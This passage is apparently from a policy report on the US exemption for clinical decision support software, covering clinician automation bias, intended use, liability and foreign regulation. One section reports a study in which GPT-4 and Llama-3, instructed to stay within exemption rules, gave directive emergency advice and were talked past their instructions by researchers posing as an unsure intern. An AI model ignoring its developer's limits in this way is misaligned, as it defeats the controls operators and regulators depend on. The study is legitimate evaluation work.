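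Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. The ranges in the table cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

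| What the radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed wrong advice much less often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Compared with that last format, the reasoning seems to have helped mainly because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps, and because radiologists followed its correct answers more readily. They showed little sign of getting better at catching errors.

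Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, accuracy was 77.6% without advice, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with a list and 94.0% with reasoning, so the advantage of reasoning over a list disappeared. They point out that this analysis leaves out the cases in which the format may have mattered most. When they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, reasoning still performed best. The study supports showing doctors reasons, but gives much weaker support to the idea that reasons protect against wrong advice.

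The result for lists is a problem for the FDA, which treats a list of options as a sign that software supports a decision without making it. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was further down the list. Radiologists still usually chose the first item. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The seven cases may also have been harder than the ones GPT-4 got wrong in the other formats, which could explain some of the difference.

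In an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, radiologists followed altered AI scores less often when they also saw heat maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: once alone, once with AI scores, and once with AI scores plus heat maps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the scores by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw an altered score before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

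This is probably the strongest result in favor of explanations, but practice may have helped the readers, who always saw the heat maps in the last of the three rounds. The researchers also created the errors by changing the scores of a model that had often been right. If they left its heat maps unchanged, a map could match the original score and conflict with the altered one, whereas a model that had really misread the mammogram would produce a map consistent with its mistake.

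In the biased-model trial, explanations did little to help clinicians resist wrong predictions, perhaps because the explanations came from the biased model itself.

### Right advice that professionals reject

A reviewer who ignores the software avoids automation bias but also loses its good advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) measured both errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice, in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They asked 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden to diagnose middle ear disease from 21 photographs of eardrums. The participants then saw the same photographs again with suggestions from a fictitious AI, which was wrong about three of them.

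| Photographs | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with a right suggestion | 67% | 83% |
| 3 with a wrong suggestion | 41% | 25% |
| All 21 | 64% | 75% |

Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 16 points, and incorrect ones lowered it by the same amount. The participants did better overall because correct suggestions were six times as common. If they had responded the same way to an AI that was wrong half the time, their overall accuracy would not have improved.

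Before they saw the AI's wrong suggestions for three photographs, participants had answered correctly 322 times. After seeing the suggestions, they changed 174 of those answers (54%) to wrong ones. But most of the final errors were on the 18 photographs where the AI was right. The average participant got about three of those wrong, and just over two of the other three. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 86%, compared with the 75% that participants achieved by using their own judgment.

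Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) came to a similar conclusion in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They had 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees from ten countries look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan three times: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice was associated with high uncertainty and harmed performance more than following incorrect advice did. The annotations made participants more willing to accept correct predictions and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding, but did not reduce reading time.

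*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience Levels* reports 499 cases in which the AI disagreed with the first diagnosis that specialists and trainees made from images of the middle ear. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these cases, and 379 of the resulting diagnoses were right. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33, so they would have done better to defer to the AI more often.

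In the same study, after seeing the AI's advice, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the right answer, so its recommendation probably didn't cause the error. People sometimes change their answers when they look at a case again, so a before-and-after comparison can make the software appear responsible for mistakes they would have made on a second look anyway.

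Professionals using AI often do worse than the AI alone, partly because they reject its advice. The AI alone did better in the trial by Goh and colleagues and in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, where GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. In the copilot trial, assisted doctors and the software alone did about equally well. Sometimes the professionals do better than the AI. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a 2024 study in which radiologists outperformed software that looked for bleeding inside the skull, and gained nothing from using it.

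The exemption's wording addresses only excessive reliance. Nothing in it would count against software whose good recommendations doctors regularly ignored, even if ignoring them harmed more patients than excessive reliance did.

### Experience and training

Professionals who know more about a task are generally better at resisting wrong advice, but all the studies found that experts were misled too. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 doctors and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound had softened from too much moisture. They first judged some photographs alone, then made 1,338 decisions with an AI's recommendation.

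Participants' odds of making a correct decision were ten times as high when the recommendation was right as when it was wrong. At those odds, someone who was right half the time with wrong advice would be right about 91% of the time with right advice. Participants who had done well without AI had 2.4 times the odds of being correct, and those with longer experience had 1.9 times the odds. How much people said they trusted AI made no significant difference. Whether the recommendation was right therefore mattered more than anything the researchers measured about the reviewer.

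In an earlier paper from the same group, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) gave 210 nurses and doctors recommendations about six wound photographs. Half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants knew they would receive recommendations but not that these could be wrong. Those with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and those without it agreed with 46%. Participants who thought the system was more beneficial also agreed with more of its wrong recommendations.

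The researchers conclude that the people who could gain most from such software are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong. Experiments on reading scans and X-rays fit this view. *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (2026) found that AI help let emergency clinicians detect critical abnormalities on head scans about as well as radiologists did, but also caused more false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that in an earlier German study, annotated AI advice significantly improved chest X-ray reading by internal medicine and emergency doctors but helped radiologists only slightly.

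This matters for the exemption because the FDA defines health professionals broadly. Software that makes a recommendation about a wound would be equally exempt whether the recommendation went to a nurse with years of specialist training or to one with none.

Experience gave less protection in the Swedish eardrum study than its summary suggests. Hedman and colleagues report that less experienced doctors were misled more often, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points among doctors with at least 11 years' experience (from 56% to 36%) and by 18 points among students (from 35% to 17%).

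In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, by contrast, radiology residents' susceptibility to automation bias depended very strongly on their level of training. Only 20 residents took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Much less is known about training in the use of AI. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of it and were still misled, but Sánchez points out that there was no untrained group to compare them with, so we can't tell how much the course helped, if at all. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial from Pakistan, has the same limitation because all 60 of its participants had been trained. The evidence for training in the medical task itself is better, though people who seek a wound care certificate may already differ from those who don't.

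Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before they started, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If AI did cause it, professionals would become less able to review the software the longer they used it.

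### Evidence from working clinics

Very few studies have looked for over-reliance among doctors treating real patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did so in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Before the appointment, two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot that took their medical history and sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist saw only their age and sex beforehand.

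If the specialists had copied the chatbot, their clinical notes for its patients should have differed from their notes for other patients. The researchers tried to sort the notes into the two groups automatically and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

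The comparison comes from ordinary clinical work and is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is much weaker evidence of how well the specialists reviewed the reports. They spent an average of 15 seconds reading each one, and their consultations were 28.7% shorter than those without a report. If the chatbot usually suggested what a specialist would have written anyway, copying would be hard to detect in the notes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so a few serious errors that specialists accepted could have gone unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary notes.

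The largest trial of AI advice in practice took place in Swedish breast screening. Sánchez reports that it randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which the readers had presumably missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

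That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation bias usually outweighs the benefits of AI. Radiologists may well have followed some wrong prompts, but the program as a whole found more cancers. Sánchez suggests that AI does well in this kind of work because it marks a spot that the radiologist can quickly inspect. To check a diagnosis written in fluent prose, a doctor may have to redo much of the reasoning. He presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they make an answer easier to verify.

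The screening software would not qualify for the exemption because it analyzes images. Exempt software is more like the language models in the vignette trials, for which there is no comparable evidence from practice.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers plant errors to have enough to study. If software is wrong 2% of the time, a doctor who reviews 50 recommendations will see about one mistake. Planting errors also lets researchers decide at random who sees wrong advice, so they can be fairly confident that the advice caused any difference. These experiments are good evidence that professionals at every level can be misled, and they allow fair comparisons between ways of presenting the same advice.

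The experiments are poor evidence of how often professionals accept wrong AI advice in practice. The table shows how much the results vary, even among experiments that measured fairly directly whether participants agreed with it.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pesapane's mammogram study | 30%, planted | 36% without heat maps, 18% with them |
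| Kücking and colleagues, wounds | 50%, planted | 39% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, scans | 20% to 35%, the model's own errors | 25% to 80%, depending on format |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, consultations | 36%, the model's own errors | 57%, or 40% when doctors could not see the advice |

Errors in well-tested software should be rarer than this, so fewer patients would be exposed to them. If software was wrong 2% of the time and doctors accepted 57% of its wrong recommendations, about 11 in every 1,000 decisions would be wrong as a result. At the error rate in the copilot trial, about 200 would be wrong.

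But the 57% might not stay the same. People who have seen several obvious mistakes in an hour are likely to become suspicious, while those who have seen none for months may stop checking. Kücking and colleagues cite a study from outside health care that linked high reliability and long experience with a system to greater trust and worse performance by its users. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to try to make the system in their experiment credible. A doctor in practice might see hundreds before the first serious error. The miss rate could therefore be higher in practice than in the laboratory, even with fewer errors in total.

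Other differences would make doctors' reviews look worse in the experiments than they are in practice. A doctor reading a vignette cannot examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day to see what happens. Nobody is harmed if she is wrong, so she has less reason to be careful. But she also usually has no patients waiting and no phone ringing, which would have the opposite effect.

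The measured effect of wrong suggestions also depends on how difficult the cases are. In the Swedish study, the three misleading suggestions came with difficult photographs, and participants got only 41% of them right on their own. That is probably realistic, because software and doctors often struggle with the same cases. If researchers instead plant errors in cases that most doctors would diagnose correctly, they will find a larger drop in accuracy, but the errors may also be easier to notice than real ones.

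The language models in these trials are old. The trials published in 2026 used GPT-4 or closely related models. Current models are much more capable, so they should give wrong advice less often. It is unclear whether doctors will catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors, because a better model's mistakes may be harder to see.

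## Intended use and "relying primarily" on software

The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends, so the miss rates in these experiments do not decide whether a product is exempt. Software can meet the condition even if most of the doctors who use it fail to review its recommendations, or never try. According to Evans and Ossorio, the developer only has to intend for its software to explain itself to doctors, and does not have to succeed. How strict this makes the condition depends on how the FDA can establish a developer's intent, and on what it means for a doctor to "rely primarily" on software.

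### How the FDA infers intent

eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the online text of the federal regulation, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say in labels, advertisements and conversation, how they designed the product, or the circumstances in which they distribute it. Those circumstances can include their knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised.

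FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) explains that the FDA typically determines a new device's intended use from the company's application, especially the draft labeling, and can consider much wider evidence once the device is on sale. A developer that considers its software exempt files no application, so the FDA has to start with what it learns after doctors are already using the product.

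The agency has long held that it can consider evidence beyond a product's label when determining its intended use. When it revised the regulation in 2021, some commenters wanted it to consider only promotional claims. It replied in the Federal Register (2021) that companies could then avoid regulation by omitting claims or making false ones, and it cited dozens of cases. In 1992, a court held that a company's latex gloves were devices. The company said it did not intend them for medical procedures, but its only customer bought them solely for that purpose. In another case, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana labeled as incense and "not for human consumption", knowing that customers bought it as a drug. The court told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information, and the jury convicted the defendants.

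A product's design can also contradict its label. The FDA gives the example of a company that sizes a stent (a small tube that holds a blood vessel open) for a use other than the one the company states.

In the gloves and incense cases, the stated use was a pretense. Decision support software is a harder case because a doctor who defers to it is still using it for its stated purpose, such as choosing a drug. She departs from the label only in how much weight she gives the advice, which nobody else can see.

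### The label and the flying pig

Evans and Ossorio note that a developer can label an opaque product for use only under a physician's supervision, urge doctors to verify each recommendation independently, and warn them not to make it the main basis of a decision. They argue that such statements tend to be decisive in practice.

Suppose a survey then finds that nine in ten users follow the software's recommendations without being able to say why it makes them, and the developer reads the survey. According to Evans and Ossorio, the developer would probably still win, because the FDA has had little success in using known misuse to prove that a company intended it. If so, any developer could escape regulation by asserting the right intent, and the condition would be unworkable.

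Evans and Ossorio wrote in 2018, and the FDA's later list of court victories makes the agency's position look stronger than they suggest. However, both sides cite the same 1977 appeals court decision, *National Nutritional Foods Association v. Matthews*. The FDA quotes it for the principle that a manufacturer's subjective claims do not bind the agency, while Evans and Ossorio cite it as an example of the agency's lack of success. The two uses are compatible, since an agency can be free to use any relevant evidence and still not have enough of it.

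The 2021 regulation also complicates their argument. Under it, the FDA will not regard a company as intending an unapproved use of a device solely because the company knows that health care providers use it that way. But this protection covers only devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized, or that are exempt from premarket notification. Exempt decision support software is in none of these groups, because legally it is not a device. Read literally, the regulation would let the FDA treat a developer's knowledge as evidence of intent more readily for exempt software than for an authorized device. The agency would still have to prove that doctors defer to the software and that the developer knows they do.

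Evans and Ossorio propose a way to enforce the condition. Evidence of how people use a product may be too weak to prove that the company intends a forbidden use, but evidence that the permitted use is impossible can disprove the company's claim to intend it. The FDA could therefore reject a developer's statement by showing that the software is so opaque that the doctors it is meant for probably could not work out why it recommends what it does. Evans and Ossorio warn that the condition is unenforceable unless the FDA has criteria, or at least a process, for telling which software doctors can understand.

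### What would show that review is impossible?

The analogy is loose because a pig cannot fly at all, whereas Evans and Ossorio would let the FDA act if doctors are merely unlikely to understand the software. If the FDA had to prove that understanding was impossible, a developer could rebut the claim by producing a few doctors who had understood a recommendation and rejected it for good reason. Doctors who had caught errors using only their own knowledge would not count.

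The answer also depends on what "basis" means. The FDA could easily show that no doctor can follow a large neural network's computation, but it doesn't ask developers to disclose that computation, so it could hardly object. If the basis includes sources and evidence of performance, nearly every developer can offer something for doctors to review. The pig argument is therefore strongest against software that displays only a score from a secret formula, and weakest against a language model that attaches guideline quotations to its answers, even if the quotations played no part in producing those answers.

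For products between these extremes, the most direct evidence would come from showing two groups of doctors the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and giving only one group the disclosed basis. If both groups accepted half of the wrong recommendations, the disclosure would not be helping doctors find errors. This would not prove that review was impossible, but it would make the developer's stated intent much less believable, particularly if the developer had run the study and changed nothing.

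The developer's conduct could also be evidence of intended use. In other cases, the government has relied on internal memoranda and statements from training sessions. An advertisement promising a treatment decision in ten seconds would be hard to reconcile with a label that tells doctors to read the validation studies. So would a screen that hides the patient data until the doctor has accepted the recommendation. But a warning about over-reliance should not count against a developer, because the FDA said in 2021 that it would not treat extra safety information about an unapproved use as evidence that a company intends that use.

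The agency may have trouble obtaining any of this evidence. Evans and Ossorio point out that exempt software is outside the FDA's usual system for reporting harm from devices. They add that contracts for electronic health records commonly include clauses that stop customers from discussing problems. They want the FDA to make developers of decision support software give up such clauses as a condition of the exemption.

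### Three readings of "rely primarily"

Even a sincere developer has to know what it is supposed to intend. Congress wrote that the professional should not rely primarily on "any of such recommendations" in a decision about an individual patient. The word "any" suggests that each decision counts separately, rather than a doctor's average behavior over a year, but it does not define "relying primarily."

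One reading of "relying primarily" depends on how much weight a doctor gives the software's advice. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her patient has a blood clot in the lung. The software estimates 90%, and she settles on 78%. She has moved 48 of the 60 percentage points between her estimate and the software's, so its advice has a weight of 80%. She presumably relies primarily on the software whenever the weight exceeds 50%. This is the most natural sense of "primarily", but the weight can't be calculated when the doctor and the software agree from the start, because there is no difference between their estimates.

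On another reading, the doctor relies primarily on the software if she would have decided differently without it. If she would have started a blood thinner at 30% anyway while waiting for a scan, the advice changed her estimate but not her decision. Researchers can estimate such effects across many consultations, as the Spanish copilot trial did by hiding the suggestions in some of them, but nobody can observe what a doctor would have done for one particular patient. Applied strictly, this reading would also defeat the purpose of the exemption, because it would mostly exempt software that never changes a decision and is therefore of little use.

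On the remaining reading, which is about justification, a doctor does not rely primarily on the software if she can defend her decision without citing it, for example by pointing to the patient's symptoms, a blood test and a guideline. This reading fits the condition's aim of giving doctors their own grounds for a decision. But the standard is easy to meet after the fact, since a competent doctor can often find a respectable argument for either of two treatments.

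A doctor who agrees with the software every time may look like a clear case of primary reliance. But consider four doctors who have each accepted its last 100 recommendations:

| Doctor | Does the software get most of the weight? | Would she have decided differently without it? | Could she justify the decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams decides first, then finds that the software agrees | No | No | Yes |
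| Baker is unsure, reads the guideline it cites and is persuaded | Perhaps | Often | Yes |
| Clark accepts without reading, in routine cases | Yes | Rarely | Usually, if asked |
| Davis accepts without reading, in cases beyond her training | Yes | Often | No |

Adams and Davis have identical records of agreement, but under every reading of "relying primarily" Adams passes and Davis fails. Baker did what Congress seems to have wanted, but she fails if the test is whether the software made a difference. Clark reviewed nothing, but she fails only if the test is how much weight she gave the software.

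The justification reading can distinguish Baker from Clark if it counts only reasons that the doctor considered before she decided. With that change, it is probably the best of the three readings. But when software finds a pattern unknown to medicine, the doctor's only reason to follow it may be that it is usually right, which is a reason to rely on it.

The choice of reading also affects how developers can advertise. A company that promotes its software as more accurate than specialists gives doctors a good reason to put most of the weight on its output, whatever the label says, and advertising is evidence of intent. Such advertising undermines the company's claim to the exemption on the weight reading, but not on the justification reading, provided the company also gives doctors reasons they can check.

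### Two language models told to stay within the exemption

A developer might try to build the intended use into a language model by instructing it to behave like exempt software. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether this works in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 that the models were decision support tools without FDA authorization and could support a professional's judgment but not replace or direct it. They also explained that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules, especially in an urgent case.

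The researchers used scenarios from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they first asked for advice about preventive care, then about an emergency such as cardiac arrest, sepsis or an opioid overdose. Finally, they tried to get around the rules by posing as an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They then repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions. The table shows how often the responses were "device-like", meaning they broke the rules.

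| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, with the rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with 48 examples added | 68% | 76% |

Adding the examples did not change the overall rates for emergencies. The zeros for preventive care are based on the final responses. In a few runs, Llama-3 started giving device-like advice, then replaced it with a refusal.

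Weissman and colleagues tested only two models, both now old, and acknowledge that other ways of instructing them might have worked better. They also based their rules on the FDA's position on specific directives and urgent decisions, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor could have reviewed the basis of the advice. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman questioned the FDA's assumption that clinicians cannot adequately review advice in an emergency. He said neither a time-critical emergency nor understanding the basis of a recommendation is clearly defined.

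The models were often helpful when they broke the rules. For example, they told users to call emergency services, and GPT-4 recommended naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. The paper describes all the suggestions as clinically appropriate. That is hard to accept, because its examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin is not a standard treatment for either.

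The study bears on intended use because an instruction to the model shows fairly clearly what its developer wants. If the model disregards the instruction in every emergency, and the developer knows this, the product's design contradicts the stated intent. The FDA said in 2021 that it may not examine a software function that a company has built in but locked during premarket review. An instruction does not lock a function effectively if a worried intern can persuade the model to ignore it. Weissman and colleagues conclude that regulators need either better ways to confine language models to an approved use or a form of authorization that is not tied to specific uses.

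### Disclaimers on AI products

According to Weissman and colleagues, most general-purpose language models come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, so the FDA does not regulate them as devices. Penn LDI reports that clinicians are increasingly using them for clinical decisions anyway, and that the models would probably meet the criteria for regulation if companies marketed them for that purpose.

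A company that says its software is "not for medical advice" is denying that it has a medical purpose. If the company says instead that the software "supports but does not replace professional judgment", it admits a medical purpose and claims something close to the exemption. A company that sells an AI search or advice service to doctors, for use with their patients, cannot credibly deny a medical purpose. It has to meet the four conditions, obtain whatever FDA authorization its product needs, or depend on the agency's enforcement discretion. If it puts "not for medical advice" in the small print anyway, it risks having the disclaimer rejected. In 1985, an appeals court told sellers of a cocaine substitute labeled as incense that "Self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent".

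The FDA (2026) returned to disclaimers in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, released for comment on 18 August. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) reports the agency's view that adding "talk to your doctor" to output that directs an action does not make it less directive. The Chamber, a business federation, agrees but complains that the FDA has not explained what makes output non-directive. It also wants the agency to apply the exclusions in section 520(o) before assessing a product's risk, and not to decide whether software is a device based solely on its use of generative AI. The last request follows the statute, whose four conditions do not mention any particular technology. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the discussion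 paper neither proposes nor changes any policy.

### Who is liable when the software is wrong

Suppose an exempt program's label tells doctors to verify its recommendations independently, but a doctor follows one without checking it and her patient suffers a serious bleed. Evans and Ossorio regard her reliance as an off-label use, one that the labeling does not cover. Off-label use of a device is legal, and federal law limits the FDA's power to interfere with it. But when it injures a patient, the physician is generally liable, not the manufacturer. The instruction to verify therefore supports both the developer's claim to the exemption and its defense in court.

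This argument relies on rules that apply to devices, and exempt software is not a device, so a court might disagree. Evans and Ossorio leave open whether the exemption will relieve developers of liability in practice.

It is reasonable to hold the doctor responsible because she can examine the patient, Congress exempted the software on the assumption that she would check it, and she might check less carefully if she faced no liability. But the threat of liability can make her catch more errors only if she is able to find them. If the model is opaque and its stated reasons look sound, she may be held liable for a mistake that no careful colleague would have noticed. She may also be blamed for rejecting a recommendation that turns out to have been right. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, reporting on a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, describes a "no-win" position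 in which doctors are expected to rely on opaque tools and still bear full accountability.

The dispute over who should be responsible for generative AI sharpened in October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views. Groups representing health care providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argued that the companies making the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Given the evidence about opaque models, they are largely right, because a developer can test its software on thousands of cases while a doctor sees one patient at a time.

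Not all doctors' organizations want to shift the whole burden. In its *White House AI Action Plan*, the American Medical Association supports limits on physicians' liability for AI errors but also wants liability "appropriately apportioned". Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, published on 2 November, that the association followed this with an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities.

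The FDA can require a device's developer to show that it performs well, but state courts and legislatures largely decide who pays when a patient is harmed. DHInsights notes that the FDA has raised the possibility of comparing generative AI with a reference clinician, and that it is unclear how this would fit with liability for harm. Good average performance would not settle who is liable, because software that outperforms the average clinician will still injure some patients, and a court has to decide an individual patient's case.

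The provider groups' proposal also concerns devices, so even if the FDA adopted it in full, developers of exempt software would have no new duties to the agency, and the doctors who use that software would be no better protected than they are now.

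## Similar human-review tests in other laws

Many laws besides the US exemption ease a company's duties when a human reviews a computer's output. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom regulate some decision support software less strictly if a health professional keeps the final judgment. Data protection rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, so a company can avoid some duties by involving a person. Some of these laws require little more than the person's presence, while others require that the person can see the basis of the output, is competent to interpret it, has authority to change the result, or actually reviews it.

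### Australia's stricter exemption

Since February 2021, Australia has exempted some decision support software from inclusion in its register of therapeutic goods, which other medical devices must join before sale. *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation*, guidance from the country's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), gives three criteria for the exemption. The software's sole purpose must be to provide or support a recommendation to a health professional. It must not directly process or analyze medical images or signals from other devices. Its manufacturer must not intend it to replace the professional's clinical judgment.

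The criterion about clinical judgment corresponds to the independent-review criterion in US law. Its wording is looser, but the TGA interprets it strictly. The software must show how it generates recommendations, cite the logic or evidence behind them, and let the professional easily verify that the recommendations are accurate. It fails if it relies on proprietary analysis or supplies information that the professional can get only from the software. The TGA's interpretation is close to the FDA's abandoned 2017 draft. A private summary of validation data, which the FDA now accepts, would probably not be enough in Australia.

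The TGA also holds that opaque software cannot be exempt, whether or not it uses machine learning. It defines an opaque system as one that people can view only in terms of its inputs and outputs. A language model that attached a perfect guideline quotation to every answer would apparently still not qualify, because nobody can follow its internal workings.

In September 2026, the TGA still stated that no AI-enabled decision support would meet the criteria. By November it had removed that sentence but kept the one about opaque systems. A model that learned a short, readable scoring formula from patient records might now qualify, at least if the developer published the formula. The position could change again. According to the TGA's *Updated classification rules for certain combination products*, the agency amended the exemption, effective 1 November 2026, to clarify when it applies and is revising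 the guidance to match.

The two regulators also differ on urgency. In one of the TGA's examples, exempt software helps emergency doctors treat severe and life-threatening asthma. It follows a published national guideline and shows all the relevant treatment options, and the doctor chooses among them. The FDA would probably consider this decision time-critical and regulate the software. The TGA's position is reasonable if emergency doctors already know the guideline, because they could then check the options in seconds. The TGA does not exempt a proprietary sepsis alarm, partly because the alarm monitors patients and does not take the doctor through its calculations.

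### What exempt developers still owe the Australian regulator

Exempt software remains a medical device in Australia. Its supplier must notify the TGA within 30 working days of first supplying it, meet general principles of safety and performance, report adverse events and follow advertising rules. The TGA can also order a recall.

The notifications give the TGA a list of products to check, whereas the FDA receives no such notifications. The TGA plans to systematically review software that suppliers have notified as exempt, according to *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a presentation by a TGA official (Harradine, 2026).

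The TGA has examined AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical notes. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the agency identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and closely examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight probably had functions that made them medical devices, two needed more investigation, and two were unlikely to be devices. Many had started as transcription tools, and some suppliers may not have previously considered the device rules. The TGA warned that when scribes recommend diagnoses or treatments, users may struggle to understand the basis of the output.

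A scribe that makes recommendations can still qualify for the exemption, but the TGA requires it to display how it generated them. The TGA treats a scribe that suggests diagnoses as a device even if it carries a "not for diagnosis" notice, and says manufacturers should reduce foreseeable misuse through design before they turn to warnings. Evans and Ossorio note that the FDA can also look beyond a product's label when it judges intent.

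None of this ensures that doctors review anything. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reports the results of a public consultation, lists complacency among the problems with AI in health care, with some users checking outputs less rigorously after a brief trial period. The TGA gives no figures, but this pattern could make a miss rate measured in a new product's first month too optimistic.

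Software that fails the exemption can still be placed in a lower risk class if its user is a health professional. *Software & AI*, an unofficial guide to the Australian rules, explains that software normally belongs in class III, the highest-risk class, if a wrong output could cause death or severe deterioration. It drops one class, to IIb, if it only gives a recommendation to a health professional and does not replace her judgment. She does not appear to need to see the basis of the recommendation for this reduction to apply. An opaque model might therefore qualify for the lower class but not the exemption, unless the TGA applies its strict reading of "clinical judgment" here too.

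### Device rules in Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Health Canada's 2019 guidance on software as a medical device excludes software that meets four criteria. Three closely follow the US criteria: the software does not analyze images or signals, it is meant to display or analyze medical information, and it is meant only to support decisions. The fourth is that the software is not intended to replace a health professional's clinical judgment. The Canadian criteria omit the US requirement that professionals be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. They also allow the software to support patients and caregivers, which the US exemption does not. Read literally, the Canadian criteria come close to requiring only that someone other than the software make the final decision.

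The United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency takes a different approach in its guidance on stand-alone software. Decision support software may fall outside the device rules if it only provides reference information and the professional relies on her own knowledge. It is likely to be a device if it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation. The agency is particularly concerned about software that interprets data for a professional who does not review the raw data.

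That concern is about what professionals do, which the US exemption does not consider. It also suggests a practical way to define review when software uses only a few items of data. This definition would not work for software that combines several hundred variables, but the British guidance would treat most of that software as a device anyway.

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption, so decision support software remains regulated even if a doctor can check its recommendations. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, which requires an outside body to assess the manufacturer. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

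### Credit scores and the EU rule on automated decisions

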